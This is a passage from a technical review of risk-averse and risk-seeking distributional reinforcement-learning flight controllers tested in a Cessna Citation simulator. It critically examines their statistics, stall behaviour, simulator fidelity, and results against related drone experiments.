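| Standard deviation of return | 177 | 32 | 31 |
| nMAE (%) | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

Compared with SAC, both DSAC variants cut the standard deviation by 82 per cent, a significant reduction for each (p = 0.000005). The reduction in nMAE is significant only for the risk-averse variant (p = 0.008), and the increase in mean return is not significant for either (p = 0.3). No published test compares the two variants with each other, but their standard deviations differ by only one point, so the more consistent training came from the distributional critic rather than from risk aversion.

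Even the gain in consistency is less certain than the p-value suggests. Seres explains in the thesis that the p-value comes from an F-test, which compares two variances. Assuming ten values per algorithm reproduces nearly all of the published F-test results, so the standard deviation must describe the spread across training runs. The test also assumes normally distributed data, and the SAC returns cannot be normally distributed. With a mean of −149 and a standard deviation of 177, a fifth of a normal distribution would lie above zero, the best possible score. One failed run could account for the whole difference. Nine SAC runs at about −93 and one at about −650 would give the published figures, and all nine would have beaten the DSAC average.

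The thesis directly compares the two DSAC variants only once, for controllers with larger networks and weaker smoothing. The standard deviation was 608 for risk-neutral training and 117 for risk-averse training (p = 0.00002), with almost identical means. Again, a single failed run out of ten would be enough to produce the gap. The standard deviation reported for the SAC controllers in this batch, 6,170, is also inconsistent with the printed reward. Under that reward, a 30-second episode always scores between −3,000 and 0, so ten scores cannot have a standard deviation much above 1,580. Either Seres used a different reward for this batch or the table contains an error.

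Seres also measured tracking with and without angle of attack as a controller input, with noisy and biased sensors, and from two starting conditions not used in training.

| Test (nMAE, %) | Angle of attack as input | SAC | Risk-neutral DSAC | Risk-averse DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Yes | 12.5 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Training conditions | No | 12.5 | 12.1 | 12.5 |
| Larger networks | Yes | 14.0 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
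| Sensor noise and bias | Yes | 13.6 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Sensor noise and bias | No | 13.2 | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| 2,000 m, 150 m/s | Yes | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| 2,000 m, 150 m/s | No | 12.8 | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| 10,000 m, 90 m/s | Yes | 20.1 | 13.9 | 22.7 |
| 10,000 m, 90 m/s | No | 107.4 | 30.2 | 14.4 |

Risk-averse training has the lower error in five rows and risk-neutral training in four. At 2,000 metres, risk-averse controllers do slightly better than risk-neutral ones if they receive the angle of attack as an input, and slightly worse if they don't. The 2023 paper reports only the version with angle of attack. For ordinary tracking, a risk tendency of this strength seems to make very little difference.

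### The pitch-up to 45 degrees

The paper's case for safety therefore depends on the stall test. Seres and colleagues kept the wings level and the pitch command high, so the aircraft climbed and lost airspeed. At 60 seconds, they set the command to 45 degrees.

A rough calculation shows why the Citation cannot follow the command. With the nose at 45 degrees and an angle of attack of 10 degrees, the aircraft would be climbing at 35 degrees, and 57 per cent of its weight would pull it back along its path. *Identification of a Cessna Citation II Model Based on Flight Test Data* (van den Hoek, de Visser and Pool, 2017) gives the maximum thrust of each of its two engines as 11.1 kilonewtons. Their combined thrust is a little under half the weight of a five-tonne aircraft, which would be too little even without drag. The speed therefore keeps falling until the nose comes down, and the angle of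 attack needed to support the aircraft rises as the speed falls.

The risk-neutral controller deflected the elevator further, and the aircraft began to oscillate in and out of the stall and lost altitude. The risk-averse controller kept the angle of attack at about 10 degrees and maintained a stable climb, but the nose stayed well short of the commanded angle. It scored slightly better than the risk-neutral controller in the first half of the flight, but earned less reward after the 45-degree command and finished with the lower return.

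The controller that stalled had the higher return, the measure used in training. A developer who trained several controllers and kept the one with the highest return on this manoeuvre would have kept the wrong one. Choosing by average tracking error would probably have led to the same choice. This is the paper's most useful result, because it shows in a concrete case that a controller can perform better and still be less safe.

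It is less clear which risk setting produced the caution. The 2023 paper gives ξ = −0.5 for its risk-averse controllers and no separate value for the stall test. The thesis describes the same manoeuvre in nearly the same words but labels the risk-averse controller Wang(−2.0), a far stronger distortion. The worst 5% of the return distribution gets about an eighth of the weight at −0.5 and almost two thirds at −2.0. For normally distributed returns, the penalty rises from half a standard deviation to two.

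The stronger setting, ξ = −2.0, would help explain the result. In the earlier invented example for the Citation reward, following the command into the stall returned −11 on average and holding back returned −28. At ξ = −0.5, no estimate of uncertainty could reverse that order. At ξ = −2.0, a standard deviation of 8.5 points for the stalling option would be enough to offset its advantage, if its returns follow a bell curve and the cautious option always returns the same amount.

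The two favourable results, good everyday tracking and restraint near the stall, may come from different controllers. The nMAE of 12.0 comes from controllers trained at −0.5. Seres reports that stronger distortion neither helped nor harmed learning, but the published tracking errors do not cover the −2.0 setting. One controller may be able to do both, but these results do not show that it can.

### What one flight can support

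This single flight is enough to prove that a controller trained only to reduce tracking error, with no rule about stalling, can avoid following a command that would stall the simulated aircraft. As Seres and colleagues rightly point out, the reward did not need a stall penalty.

This result is not enough evidence to attribute the behaviour to risk aversion. The paper describes one response for each type of controller and doesn't report how many of the ten behaved that way. Controllers trained with different random seeds can behave very differently in situations they never practised. If half of all controllers avoided the stall however they were trained, comparing one of each type would still produce this result one time in four. Counting how many of each type avoid the stall would be easy, because the code is public and a simulated flight takes almost no computation. If eight of ten risk-averse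 controllers avoided the stall and only two of ten risk-neutral ones did, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about once in 90 trials.

The manoeuvre also covers only one way into a stall, with level wings, still air and perfect sensors. Aircraft also stall in steep turns, with ice on the wings or after a sudden gust, and a controller that holds back in a slow pitch-up might not do so in any of these. The test does not show whether a controller is too cautious. A crew escaping from terrain may need all the climb the aircraft can give, so a controller that backs off too early would be dangerous too. Testing for that would require demanding but achievable commands as well as the impossible ones. The link between risk aversion and smoother flight may not be general either, since later tests of RUN-DSAC suggest the opposite for oscillation.

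### How real the simulated stall was

Seres and colleagues describe their simulator as a validated high-fidelity model, citing van den Hoek and colleagues. That model is valid for normal flight before the stall, and its creators planned to add a stall model later. Its lift equation is linear in angle of attack, so an aircraft simulated with those equations would keep gaining lift as the angle increased and would never lose lift in a stall.

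The thesis explains the discrepancy. Seres used an older simulator, DASMAT, built from flight data of a Cessna Citation 500, a related aircraft with a different wing, fuselage length and engine performance. As evidence that DASMAT is valid, the thesis gives errors of 9 and 13 per cent for the longitudinal forces and moments, and 7 and 9 per cent for the lateral ones. These appear to be rounded versions of the figures that van den Hoek and colleagues published for DASMAT to show how much their new model improved on it. They also reported that the new model explained 76 per cent of the variation in the measured pitching moment, which turns the nose up or down. DASMAT explained none of it, so always predicting the average measurement would have been about as accurate.

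That is a serious weakness for a test that consists of pulling the nose up. Seres claims only that the model is realistic "in nominal flight conditions", which do not include a near-stall at a commanded pitch of 45 degrees. Researchers still use the simulator for this line of work. In *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026) planned to combine RUN-DSAC with a method that keeps learning in flight, and test the combination in DASMAT.

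In December 2018, test pilots stalled Delft's own Citation II on two flights (van Ingen, de Visser and Pool, 2021, *Stall Model Identification of a Cessna Citation II from Flight Test Data*). The aircraft stalled at an angle of attack of around 12 degrees, and the 34 recorded manoeuvres, most of them at around 5,500 metres, reached angles of up to 22 degrees. If the simulated wing behaves similarly, the risk-averse controller stopped about 2 degrees short of the stall. This is a believable place to stop, but the margin is thin, since at an airspeed of 60 metres per second an upward gust of about 2 metres per second would use it up.

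The real stalls were also mild. The aircraft tended to recover by itself, and the pilots had to apply elevator to stall it again, so some recordings are a series of short stalls. The risk-neutral controller's oscillation looks rather like this, with the controller repeatedly undoing the aircraft's recovery. But the pilots entered their stalls gently, losing about one knot per second in the wings-level cases, and an aircraft pitching up towards 45 degrees slows much faster.

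Assuming perfect sensors matters more near the stall than in ordinary flight. As a wing approaches the stall, the separating airflow shakes the aircraft. Van Ingen and colleagues found that this buffet particularly disturbed the angle-of-attack signal from the nose boom. They removed the disturbance afterwards with a filter that needs the complete recording, so a controller could not use it in flight. Seres tested the controllers with sensor noise only in ordinary tracking, with angle-of-attack noise of about 0.015 degrees. Van den Hoek and colleagues list a figure of 0.2 degrees for the aircraft's angle-of-attack vane, about 13 times as large, even without buffet.

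### A second approach to the stall

Another test in the thesis, at 10,000 metres, was probably also close to the stall, although Seres does not present it that way. Air at that altitude is about 41 per cent as dense as at 2,000 metres, so at the same true airspeed of 90 metres per second, the wing needs about 2.4 times the lift coefficient to hold the aircraft up. Given the lift slope measured by van den Hoek and colleagues, level flight takes an angle of attack of roughly 2 or 3 degrees at 2,000 metres and 8 to 11 degrees at 10,000 metres.

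At this altitude, the risk-averse controllers did better than the risk-neutral ones without angle of attack as an input, with an nMAE of 14.4 against 30.2. With angle of attack included, as in the stall manoeuvre, they did worse, with 22.7 against 13.9. Seres concludes that risk-averse controllers can cope with unexplored conditions where the other types degrade, but only half of the altitude results support this. None of the differences from SAC at this altitude is statistically significant, because a few controllers that lose control can dominate an average of ten.

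The metric is also ambiguous. An nMAE of 22.7 could mean that the risk-averse controllers lost control, or that they held the nose down to avoid a stall, as in the 45-degree manoeuvre. Counting the flights that exceeded the stall angle would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether the source of the uncertainty matters

Seres and colleagues argue that the source of the critic's uncertainty is irrelevant to safety. The argument has some merit for a finished controller in flight, because staying out of the stall protects the passengers regardless of why the controller does it.

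But the argument relies on the critic being uncertain where data are missing, and data were certainly missing near the stall. Training episodes lasted 30 seconds, too short to reproduce the long loss of airspeed that preceded the decisive command at 60 seconds. The critic had probably learned something about these conditions, though. Its memory could hold a million time steps and training produced only 750,000, so the erratic flights of the first few episodes stayed in the data throughout training. Some of them may have included high angles of attack, though barely trained controllers flew them.

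The thesis offers direct evidence that a lack of data does not reliably widen the estimated distribution. Early in training, when the critic had the least data, Seres found its variance "significantly smaller than expected" and attributed this to the network's random initial values. The estimated quantiles were also often out of order, with lower quantiles assigned higher returns than upper ones, and a variance calculated from such quantiles has no clear meaning. The critic may well have improved by the end of training, but near the stall it still had to extrapolate.

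Risk aversion cannot correct for a spread that is too small, because it only multiplies the critic's estimate of the spread. In the invented example, suppose the critic extrapolates a mean of −11 for the unexplored pull-up with a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 8.5. The Wang score at ξ = −2.0 is then −17, and the controller pulls up. The developer would have to set ξ below −5.6 to prevent the pull-up, and could not tell this from the training results.

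Even when the critic's estimate has a wide spread, the source of that spread matters because it determines whether the controller will stay cautious. The simulator has no turbulence, so whether the aircraft stalls depends entirely on its state and the control inputs. If the controller avoided the stall mainly because it had rarely been there, more practice at high angles of attack would narrow the spread. Because the reward does not penalise stalling, the controller could then learn that following the command scores better and fly into the stall, even though most engineers would expect more thorough training to improve safety.

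Some of the spread would remain after more training, because the controller does not receive its airspeed or altitude. The same seven inputs can describe a fast aircraft that will respond normally and a slow one that is about to stall, so the critic models the difference as randomness. The Citation already measures airspeed, and adding it to the inputs would reduce this part of the uncertainty too, and perhaps the caution with it. A developer could test this by training more controllers with airspeed as an input and many more high-angle flights, then repeating the pitch-up. If the risk-averse controllers were still more cautious, the case for them would be much stronger.

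Simulator errors are another source of uncertainty. The critic cannot detect them from its training data because every training flight used the same faulty pitching moment. Its estimate could therefore be narrow and well supported by that data but still wrong for the real aircraft. Seres recommends giving the critic information about uncertainty in the model's parameters. This could mean varying the simulated aerodynamics between training flights, over a range that reflects how badly the model fits the flight data.

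## Simulation of gusts and failures: better tracking with more oscillation

One pitch-up manoeuvre is weak evidence of how a risk tendency affects flight in general. Homola and colleagues tested their controllers in the same Citation simulator under thirteen conditions, including a gust, ice and a jammed rudder. The controllers trained with a risk-averse objective had the lowest tracking error in all thirteen. But they oscillated more than the risk-seeking ones when the aircraft was near the stall or had a damaged control surface, which tracking errors alone would not have shown.

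### What the risk term does during training

RUN-DSAC adds μ times the standard deviation of an action's returns to their mean. μ starts at −1 (Conservative) or +1 (Risky) and gradually moves to zero by episode 125 of 250. Homola and colleagues phased out the term because the spread of returns should shrink anyway as the learner gains experience with the aircraft.

Early in training, the term strongly affects how the learner treats the edge of the flight envelope. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of incurring a 1,000-point penalty for leaving the envelope and otherwise returns zero. Its mean return is −100 and its standard deviation is 300. The Conservative objective scores it at −400. The Risky objective scores it at +200, higher than the zero it gives an action with no chance of the penalty. At full strength, the Risky objective ranks any action whose chance of the penalty is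 between zero and one half above an action with no chance of it.

The training results fit this arithmetic.

| | SAC | DSAC | Conservative | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to reach an average return of −2,000 | 69 | 17 | 9 | 38 |
| Episodes before training flights were crash-free (approximate) | 250 | not stated | 25 | 125 |
| Average return at the end of training | −1,370 | −308 | −253 | −448 |
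| nMAE in training conditions (%) | 23.53 ± 4.40 | 5.95 ± 1.15 | 3.95 ± 0.42 | 9.36 ± 2.48 |

A "crash" here means crossing one of the limits on altitude, pitch or roll, so a flight that stalled within those limits would still count as crash-free. Homola and colleagues point out that the Risky controllers stopped crashing at about the time the risk term reached zero. They regard the early success of Conservative training as a safety advantage and suggest that the method could suit learning in flight. That advantage matters only if the controller learns in a real aircraft, where 25 episodes with occasional departures from the envelope would be far too many. If a policy is trained in a simulator and then frozen, crashes during training waste only computing time.

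Crashes also reduce the amount of training, because the algorithm updates its networks once per time step and a crash ends the episode. If Risky flights lasted half their full length on average until episode 125, for example, the Risky controllers would have had a quarter fewer updates over the 250 episodes than controllers that never crashed. Some of their extra tracking error may therefore come from less training. Comparing the algorithms after equal numbers of time steps would remove this difference.

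### Thirteen tests of the finished controllers

Each test flight lasts 80 seconds and follows a fixed sequence of pitch and roll commands. Conservative controllers tracked better than DSAC controllers in every test, and Risky controllers tracked worse. The table shows which of these differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Test | Change from the training conditions | Conservative better than DSAC | Risky worse than DSAC |
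|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None | Significant | Significant |
| Gust | Vertical wind of 15 feet per second for 3 seconds | Significant | Significant |
| Sensor noise | Noise and bias on the controller's inputs | Significant | Significant |
| High speed | 150 instead of 90 metres per second | Significant | Not significant |
| High altitude | 10,000 instead of 2,000 metres | Significant | Not significant |
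| Near-stall | Pitch command of 40 degrees | Significant | Not significant |
| Ice | Lift curve reduced by 30 per cent, more drag | Significant | Significant |
| Centre of gravity aft | Moved by 0.25 metres | Significant | Not significant |
| Centre of gravity forward | Moved by 0.25 metres | Significant | Significant |
| Limited aileron | Deflection within 1 degree either way | Significant | Significant |
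| Limited elevator | Deflection within 2.5 degrees either way | Significant | Not significant |
| Damaged elevator | 70 per cent less effective | Significant | Significant |
| Jammed rudder | Stuck at 15 degrees | Not significant | Not significant |

The improvement in tracking looks real. In the nominal test, the Conservative controllers' tracking error is a third lower than that of the DSAC controllers (p = 0.0004), a gap of about five standard errors. If the errors in both groups are roughly normally distributed, a random Conservative controller would track better than a random DSAC controller about 95 per cent of the time. Of the 26 comparisons in the table, 19 are significant; chance alone would produce one or two.

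However, the thirteen results are not independent, because the same ten controllers of each type flew every test. A batch that happened to train well would do well in all of them. Homola and colleagues describe their figures as coming from ten independent evaluations. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Homola, 2024), the thesis behind the paper, clarifies that the plots show the average response of ten separately trained controllers. The standard deviations therefore measure the spread across training runs, not across flights, and ten controllers are too few to establish a low failure rate.

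The t-tests assume normally distributed data, which is clearly wrong for some of the learning measures. The Risky controllers took 38 episodes on average to reach a return of −2,000, with a standard deviation of 33. If those episode counts were normally distributed, one controller in eight would have reached the target before training began. The assumption matters less for the tracking errors, because the gap between Conservative and DSAC is large compared with the spread.

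Two of the tests are also milder than they sound. At an airspeed of 90 metres per second, the gust changes the angle of attack by about 3 degrees. It lasts for less than 4 per cent of the flight, so the tracking error in that test mostly measures flight without the gust. In the noise test, the published variance for the angle-of-attack signal implies a standard deviation of about a thousandth of a degree, far below the 0.2 degrees listed for the real aircraft's vane.

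The SAC baseline is unusually weak. Its error of 23.5 per cent is nearly twice the 12.5 per cent that Seres and colleagues found for SAC in the same simulator, although the two studies used different command sequences and DSAC did much better in this study than in theirs. Homola and colleagues included SAC runs that failed to converge, which is fairer than leaving them out. But the thesis describes a hyperparameter search using DSAC, and the paper applies the shared settings to all the algorithms, stating that they proved optimal for each. The comparison between Conservative and DSAC is more informative because they share the same critic and settings.

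### Why the tracking error misses the oscillation

Homola and colleagues found that the Risky controllers oscillated least near the stall, in the gust and ice tests, and with faults that changed how the control surfaces worked. The Conservative controllers oscillated less than the risk-neutral DSAC controllers near the stall and in the gust and ice tests, but more with the control-surface faults.

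The contrast is clearest with the jammed rudder. Both RUN-DSAC variants commanded the rudder in the opposite direction, which had no effect because it was stuck. They had learned to move the ailerons together with the rudder, so they deflected the ailerons too, which happened to counteract the roll caused by the sideslip. The aircraft settled at about 10 degrees of sideslip with a steady roll error. In this unusual state, the Conservative controllers oscillated strongly, while the Risky ones hardly oscillated.

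Most of the score in this test came from a large sideslip error that neither variant could remove, so the oscillation had little effect. The nMAE also penalizes oscillation only lightly in general. If the pitch swings in a sine wave of amplitude A around the commanded value, the average absolute error is 2A/π, or about 0.64A. A steady offset of 3 degrees scores the same as a continuous swing of 4.7 degrees either way. The score also doesn't depend on the frequency, even though a 2-degree swing once a second has a peak pitch rate of about 13 degrees per second, ten times that of the same swing once every ten seconds.

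The Conservative controllers benefit from a related feature of the score in normal flight. They leave a residual roll offset of about 2 degrees and fall about 3 degrees short on 30-degree roll commands, but in the score their precise pitch control more than makes up for these roll errors. Homola and colleagues suggest that these controllers may implicitly prioritize pitch because pitch errors carry a greater risk of stalling. The reward weights pitch and roll errors equally and has no term for stalling, so the tracking pattern alone is not enough evidence for that explanation.

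Training uses the same absolute errors as the test score, so it does not directly favor a steady offset over an oscillation. The smoothness penalty applies to states in the training data, so it cannot guarantee smooth flight with a jammed rudder. Homola and colleagues warn that oscillating control signals can make actuators overheat and fail, and they reject SAC as structurally unsuitable for flight partly because of its large oscillations.

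The paper ranks oscillation from plotted flight histories and gives no numerical measure of it. The plots average ten controllers, which could distort the comparison. If the ten oscillate with the same amplitude but at random phases, the average line swings about 28 per cent as far as each individual flight, whereas if they oscillate in step it shows the full swing. Conservative training produces more similar controllers, so their oscillations are more likely to line up. The shaded bands around the average should reveal some of the oscillation that averaging hides in the Risky group, but measuring each flight separately would be much more convincing.

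The near-stall test also conflicts with the 2023 result, in which a risk-averse controller held back from following an impossible pitch command. In the near-stall test, the Conservative controllers followed the steep command more closely than the others and earned the highest reward, but the aircraft had stall-induced oscillations, so the better tracking did not indicate greater caution.

In this test, the critic's estimated spread of returns rose for all three distributional controllers as the aircraft pitched up, as it should in unfamiliar conditions. But the spread was lowest for the Conservative controllers, which had the least experience of extreme angles of attack, and highest for the Risky controllers, which had the most. The spread therefore did not show which controllers lacked experience, and a monitor that selected the controller with the narrowest spread would have selected one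 with the least experience of stall.

### Two explanations, each with a gap

Homola and colleagues first compare the controllers to a classical feedback loop with an adjustable gain, which sets how large a correction the controller makes for a given error. When the air is thinner or the aircraft is slower, control surfaces become less effective and the aircraft's natural damping weakens. A controller with a low gain may then correct too little and too late, allowing the oscillation to grow. Homola and colleagues propose that Risky controllers behave as if they had the highest gain, DSAC controllers the lowest, and Conservative controllers something in between.

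If this explanation is correct, risky controllers should be the smoothest at high altitude and the least smooth at high speed. Aerodynamic forces are proportional to dynamic pressure, which depends on air density and the square of airspeed. At 10,000 metres, dynamic pressure is about 41 per cent of its training value, so a fixed controller acts as if its gain were lower. At 150 metres per second, dynamic pressure is about 2.8 times its training value, so the controller acts as if its gain were much higher. The pitch rates that Homola and colleagues plotted for the two tests support both predictions.

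The gain analogy also fits the roll commands, where Risky controllers reach the full commanded angle and Conservative ones fall short. It fits the pitch commands less well, because a higher gain usually reduces steady error, but the Risky controllers track pitch less accurately than the Conservative ones.

Homola and colleagues acknowledge that differences in gain do not explain why the Conservative controllers also oscillated more with a limited elevator or jammed rudder at normal dynamic pressure. The limited elevator is weak evidence against the gain explanation, because a surface at its limit also responds less to a growing error, much as it would with a lower gain. The jammed rudder is stronger evidence, because it leaves the elevator and ailerons as effective as before.

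Their second explanation is overfitting, which means that a controller learns the training conditions so closely that it performs worse in other conditions. A Conservative controller avoids actions with uncertain results, so it encounters a narrower range of situations during training. To support this, Homola and colleagues plotted the angles of attack that each type of controller encountered in a single training run. The Risky controller had the widest range, including extreme angles, and the Conservative controller reached extreme angles less often than the DSAC controller.

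Limited exposure may well make a controller unstable in unfamiliar conditions, but there is little evidence for this here. With only one run of each type, we cannot tell how much the range varies between runs. The plot also covers only angle of attack, whereas the main difficulty with a jammed rudder is sideslip. Overfitting would normally cause a controller to lose its advantage outside the training conditions, but the Conservative controllers had the lowest tracking error in all twelve unfamiliar tests, so any overfitting affected their smoothness rather than their average accuracy.

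Neither exposure nor gain alone explains how the controllers ranked for oscillation in both groups of tests. If exposure alone determined oscillation, the Conservative controllers should have oscillated most near the stall, because they had seen the fewest extreme angles, but the DSAC controllers oscillated more. If gain alone determined it, the Conservative controllers should not have oscillated most with damaged control surfaces, but they did. Both may matter, gain more when the air is less effective and exposure more when the aircraft responds in a new way.

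Researchers could separate the two explanations fairly easily. The actor is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, so they could calculate its effective gain directly, as the change in elevator command for a small change in pitch error, instead of inferring it from the flights. To test exposure, they could start some Conservative training flights at high angles of attack or with large sideslip. If the oscillation disappeared while the gain stayed the same, exposure would be the better explanation.

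### A risk tendency or an exploration schedule

The risk term is gone by the second half of training, so any lasting difference between the two variants must come from the experience they collected and the network weights they reached in the first half. The memory is again large enough to keep every flight, so the updates in episode 250 still draw on the crashes or the careful flying of episode 1.

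The risk term may therefore work mainly as an exploration schedule. Conservative training quickly steers the learner towards controllable flight, which leaves it more time to refine its tracking than Risky training, which sends it into unusual states. This would explain the difference in accuracy without assuming that the finished Conservative controller is cautious, and that controller did follow a 40-degree pitch command into the stall.

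On this reading, the results do not show how a controller would behave if its objective stayed risk-averse to the end. They also do not show that risk aversion itself improves tracking, because any method that reduced early crashes might have a similar effect. A useful experiment would train one group with μ fixed at −1 and another with μ at −1 only after episode 125. Homola and colleagues propose a related schedule that starts with a high positive μ and ends with a negative one, so that the learner explores widely before becoming conservative. If that produced accurate and smooth controllers, the apparent trade-off would be due to the training schedule.

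The printed algorithm raises a more basic doubt about what the Conservative runs did. It sets the risk factor in each episode by

μ = max( μ_start − (μ_start − μ_end) · episode/125, 0 )

For the Risky form, μ_start is 1 and μ_end is 0, and the formula gives the intended decline from 1 to 0. For the Conservative form, μ_start is −1, so the first expression inside the brackets is negative until episode 125 and μ stays at zero. The expression then becomes positive, and μ climbs to 1 by episode 250. Under this rule, Conservative RUN-DSAC would be risk-neutral for the first half of training and increasingly risk-seeking in the second, but never risk-averse. Homola prints the same rule in the thesis, so it is not a typesetting error introduced in the conference paper.

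The same listing has a second discrepancy. It calculates the mean for the new action proposed by the actor, but the standard deviation for the action stored in memory. Changing the actor's weights does not change a stored action, so the standard deviation would not influence the actor's updates in either variant. The paper's main equations use the new action for both quantities, as the method requires.

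The experiments almost certainly used different code from the printed listing. If the listing were accurate, the Conservative, DSAC and Risky controllers would differ only by chance, which is unlikely to produce average errors as far apart as 3.95, 5.95 and 9.36 per cent with such small spreads. Most likely, Homola wrote the pseudocode with the Risky form in mind and simplified the notation. The cause of the Conservative controller's improvement is therefore less certain than its size, but Homola has made the code public, so another researcher could check the risk factor and repeat the runs.

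### Related controllers that keep learning in flight

Two other Delft studies cast doubt on some of these rankings. Both combine a frozen, pre-trained policy with Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming (IDHP), which keeps learning during flight. At each time step, IDHP fits a linear model to the latest changes in the aircraft's state and control surfaces. It uses this model to estimate how each surface would affect the tracking error, then adjusts a small set of weights added to the frozen policy.

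Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen (2025), in *Safe & Intelligent Control*, trained three SAC and three DSAC policies and tested each with and without IDHP. Each entry below is the average of 15 flights, five per policy.

| Test (nMAE, %) | SAC | DSAC | SAC with IDHP | DSAC with IDHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying pitch and roll | 20.1 | 22.5 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| Constant attitude | 11.1 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
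| Varying roll only | 16.6 | 18.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Varying roll, elevator 70 per cent less effective | 18.4 | 22.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Varying roll, ailerons 90 per cent less effective | 28.5 | 28.7 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

DSAC with IDHP has the lowest error in every test, but without IDHP, SAC beats DSAC every time, the reverse of what Homola and colleagues found. One poor DSAC policy probably accounts for much of this, since its lowest error during training was 11.8 per cent, compared with 7.0 and 7.6 per cent for the other two. With only three policies of each type, one bad training run can change the ranking. Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen tried to assess this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their results, and estimated that SAC had a slightly better than 60 per cent chance of outperforming DSAC. But resampling 15 flights cannot show what a fourth or fifth training run would have produced.

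The sensor-noise test adds almost no evidence, because it appears to use the published variance of the rate sensors as a standard deviation, which would make the noise about 1,600 times too small. The frozen SAC and DSAC policies scored 16.6 and 18.7 per cent, respectively, both with and without the noise.

The DSAC policies in this study use the Wang distortion, but the published settings omit its parameter, so the results provide little evidence about risk aversion. They are another example of accurate tracking with rougher motion. In the averaged traces from the noise test, the roll rate exceeded 20 degrees per second with IDHP but stayed below 10 without it.

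Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia provides a closer test by training RUN-DSAC with a positive μ, which is equivalent to the Risky form. The tests used eight random seeds and lasted 30 seconds.

| Test (nMAE, %) | SAC | DSAC | Risky RUN-DSAC | SAC with IDHP | DSAC with IDHP | Risky RUN-DSAC with IDHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 6.30 | 9.35 | 8.30 | 2.18 | 4.04 | 2.64 |
| Elevator limited to 2.5 degrees | 8.56 | 10.93 | 9.73 | 6.81 | 7.25 | 5.99 |
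| Rudder jammed at −15 degrees | 71.84 | 299.55 | 67.07 | 35.74 | 24.68 | 28.68 |
| Horizontal tail reduced by 30 per cent | 8.68 | 12.96 | 11.96 | 3.42 | 5.68 | 4.13 |
| Ice | 6.83 | 9.59 | 8.92 | 2.45 | 4.36 | 2.94 |

The study supports part of the earlier finding, because the Risky policy moved the control surfaces more smoothly than SAC or DSAC in normal flight. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia also judged smoothness from the flight histories, so there is still no numerical comparison.

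The tracking results weaken the rest of the pattern, because Risky RUN-DSAC tracked better than DSAC in all five tests here but worse in all thirteen tests by Homola and colleagues. SAC tracked better than both in four of the five tests. The studies are not exact replications, since the DSAC baseline here used a Wang distortion rather than the plain mean, and the pre-trained policies did not receive angle of attack as an input. Even so, a ranking that changes with these details is not a reliable basis for choosing a risk tendency.

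The most worrying disagreement with Homola and colleagues is over the jammed rudder. They found minimal disturbance with their Risky controllers, but in this study the Risky policy failed to track once the rudder stuck, with an average pitch error larger than the whole reference range. The rudder jammed in the opposite direction to theirs, 10 seconds into the flight. A controller robust to a jammed rudder should cope with either direction and with a sudden failure. IDHP reduced the pitch and roll errors considerably, but no controller could restore control of sideslip.

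Neither study includes a Conservative RUN-DSAC controller, so the main comparison, between accurate Conservative control and smooth Risky control, still comes from one set of experiments. The trade-off between low tracking error and smoothness has broader support. With part of the horizontal tail missing, SAC with IDHP had the lowest error, 3.42 per cent, while all three control surfaces oscillated rapidly and widely throughout the flight. The Risky policy with IDHP had a slightly higher error, 4.13 per cent, but its oscillations soon died down.

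In the ice test, the Risky policy with IDHP had an error of 2.94 per cent, only 0.3 percentage points above its error in normal flight. But the aircraft steadily lost airspeed and then altitude, because ice had reduced its lift and increased its drag and the controller could not control thrust.

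## Evidence from drones, robots, spacecraft and real aircraft

All the evidence on risk-sensitive control of the Citation comes from simulation. Tests on a small drone and a wheeled robot give better evidence that risk aversion can prevent accidents, because the accidents are collisions, which are easy to count. Learned controllers have flown full-size aircraft, including the Citation, but the Citation flights did not use a risk measure. So far, little of the evidence about risk tendency comes from real aircraft.

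### A drone that adjusts its caution in flight

Liu, Van Kampen and De Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, trained a 27.5-gram quadcopter to reach a goal among obstacles. It detects only what lies in the path of its four laser beams, which point forward, back, left and right. Ten times a second, it chooses one of four directions and one of three speeds up to 1 metre per second. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 25 for a collision, with small penalties for taking time and for flying within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

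The drone has a distributional critic but no separate actor. At each step, it calculates the CVaR of every available action from the critic's quantiles and takes the action with the highest CVaR. Changing the CVaR level α therefore changes its behaviour immediately, which is impossible with the frozen actors in the Citation studies.

To set α, the drone uses the spread of the worse half of the return distribution:

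RTV = the average of (quantile − median)² over the quantiles below the median

Liu and colleagues call this the right truncated variance. Unlike the standard deviation in RUN-DSAC, it ignores outcomes that are better than expected. Whenever RTV rises, the drone lowers α and becomes more cautious. The published rule adds up these changes step by step, so with the published settings it simplifies to

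α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(RTV − k))

where k depends on the starting conditions. Liu and colleagues describe the method as forecasting, but α depends only on the current spread. The response is also steep. A rise of 4.4 in RTV takes α from 0.91 to 0.19, and even a 1 per cent chance of falling 25 points below the median adds 12.5. Near the threshold, the drone more or less switches between risk-neutral and strongly risk-averse flight.

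The table gives the results for 100 simulated layouts with 12 obstacles each.

| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average time (s) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 0.1 | 59 | 17 | 24 | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| Fixed, α = 0.25 | 67 | 25 | 8 | 13.2 | 21.6 |
| Fixed, α = 0.5 | 66 | 28 | 6 | 9.5 | 19.8 |
| Fixed, α = 0.75 | 62 | 31 | 7 | 8.6 | 18.3 |
| Risk-neutral, α = 1 | 57 | 41 | 2 | 8.1 | 16.3 |
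| Adaptive | 70 | 15 | 15 | 11.8 | 24.9 |

Drones with more cautious settings collided less often but flew more slowly. The adaptive drone's main advantage over the most cautious fixed setting was speed. With six obstacles, the adaptive drone collided slightly more often, 17 times compared with 15. The caution setting made little difference with two obstacles.

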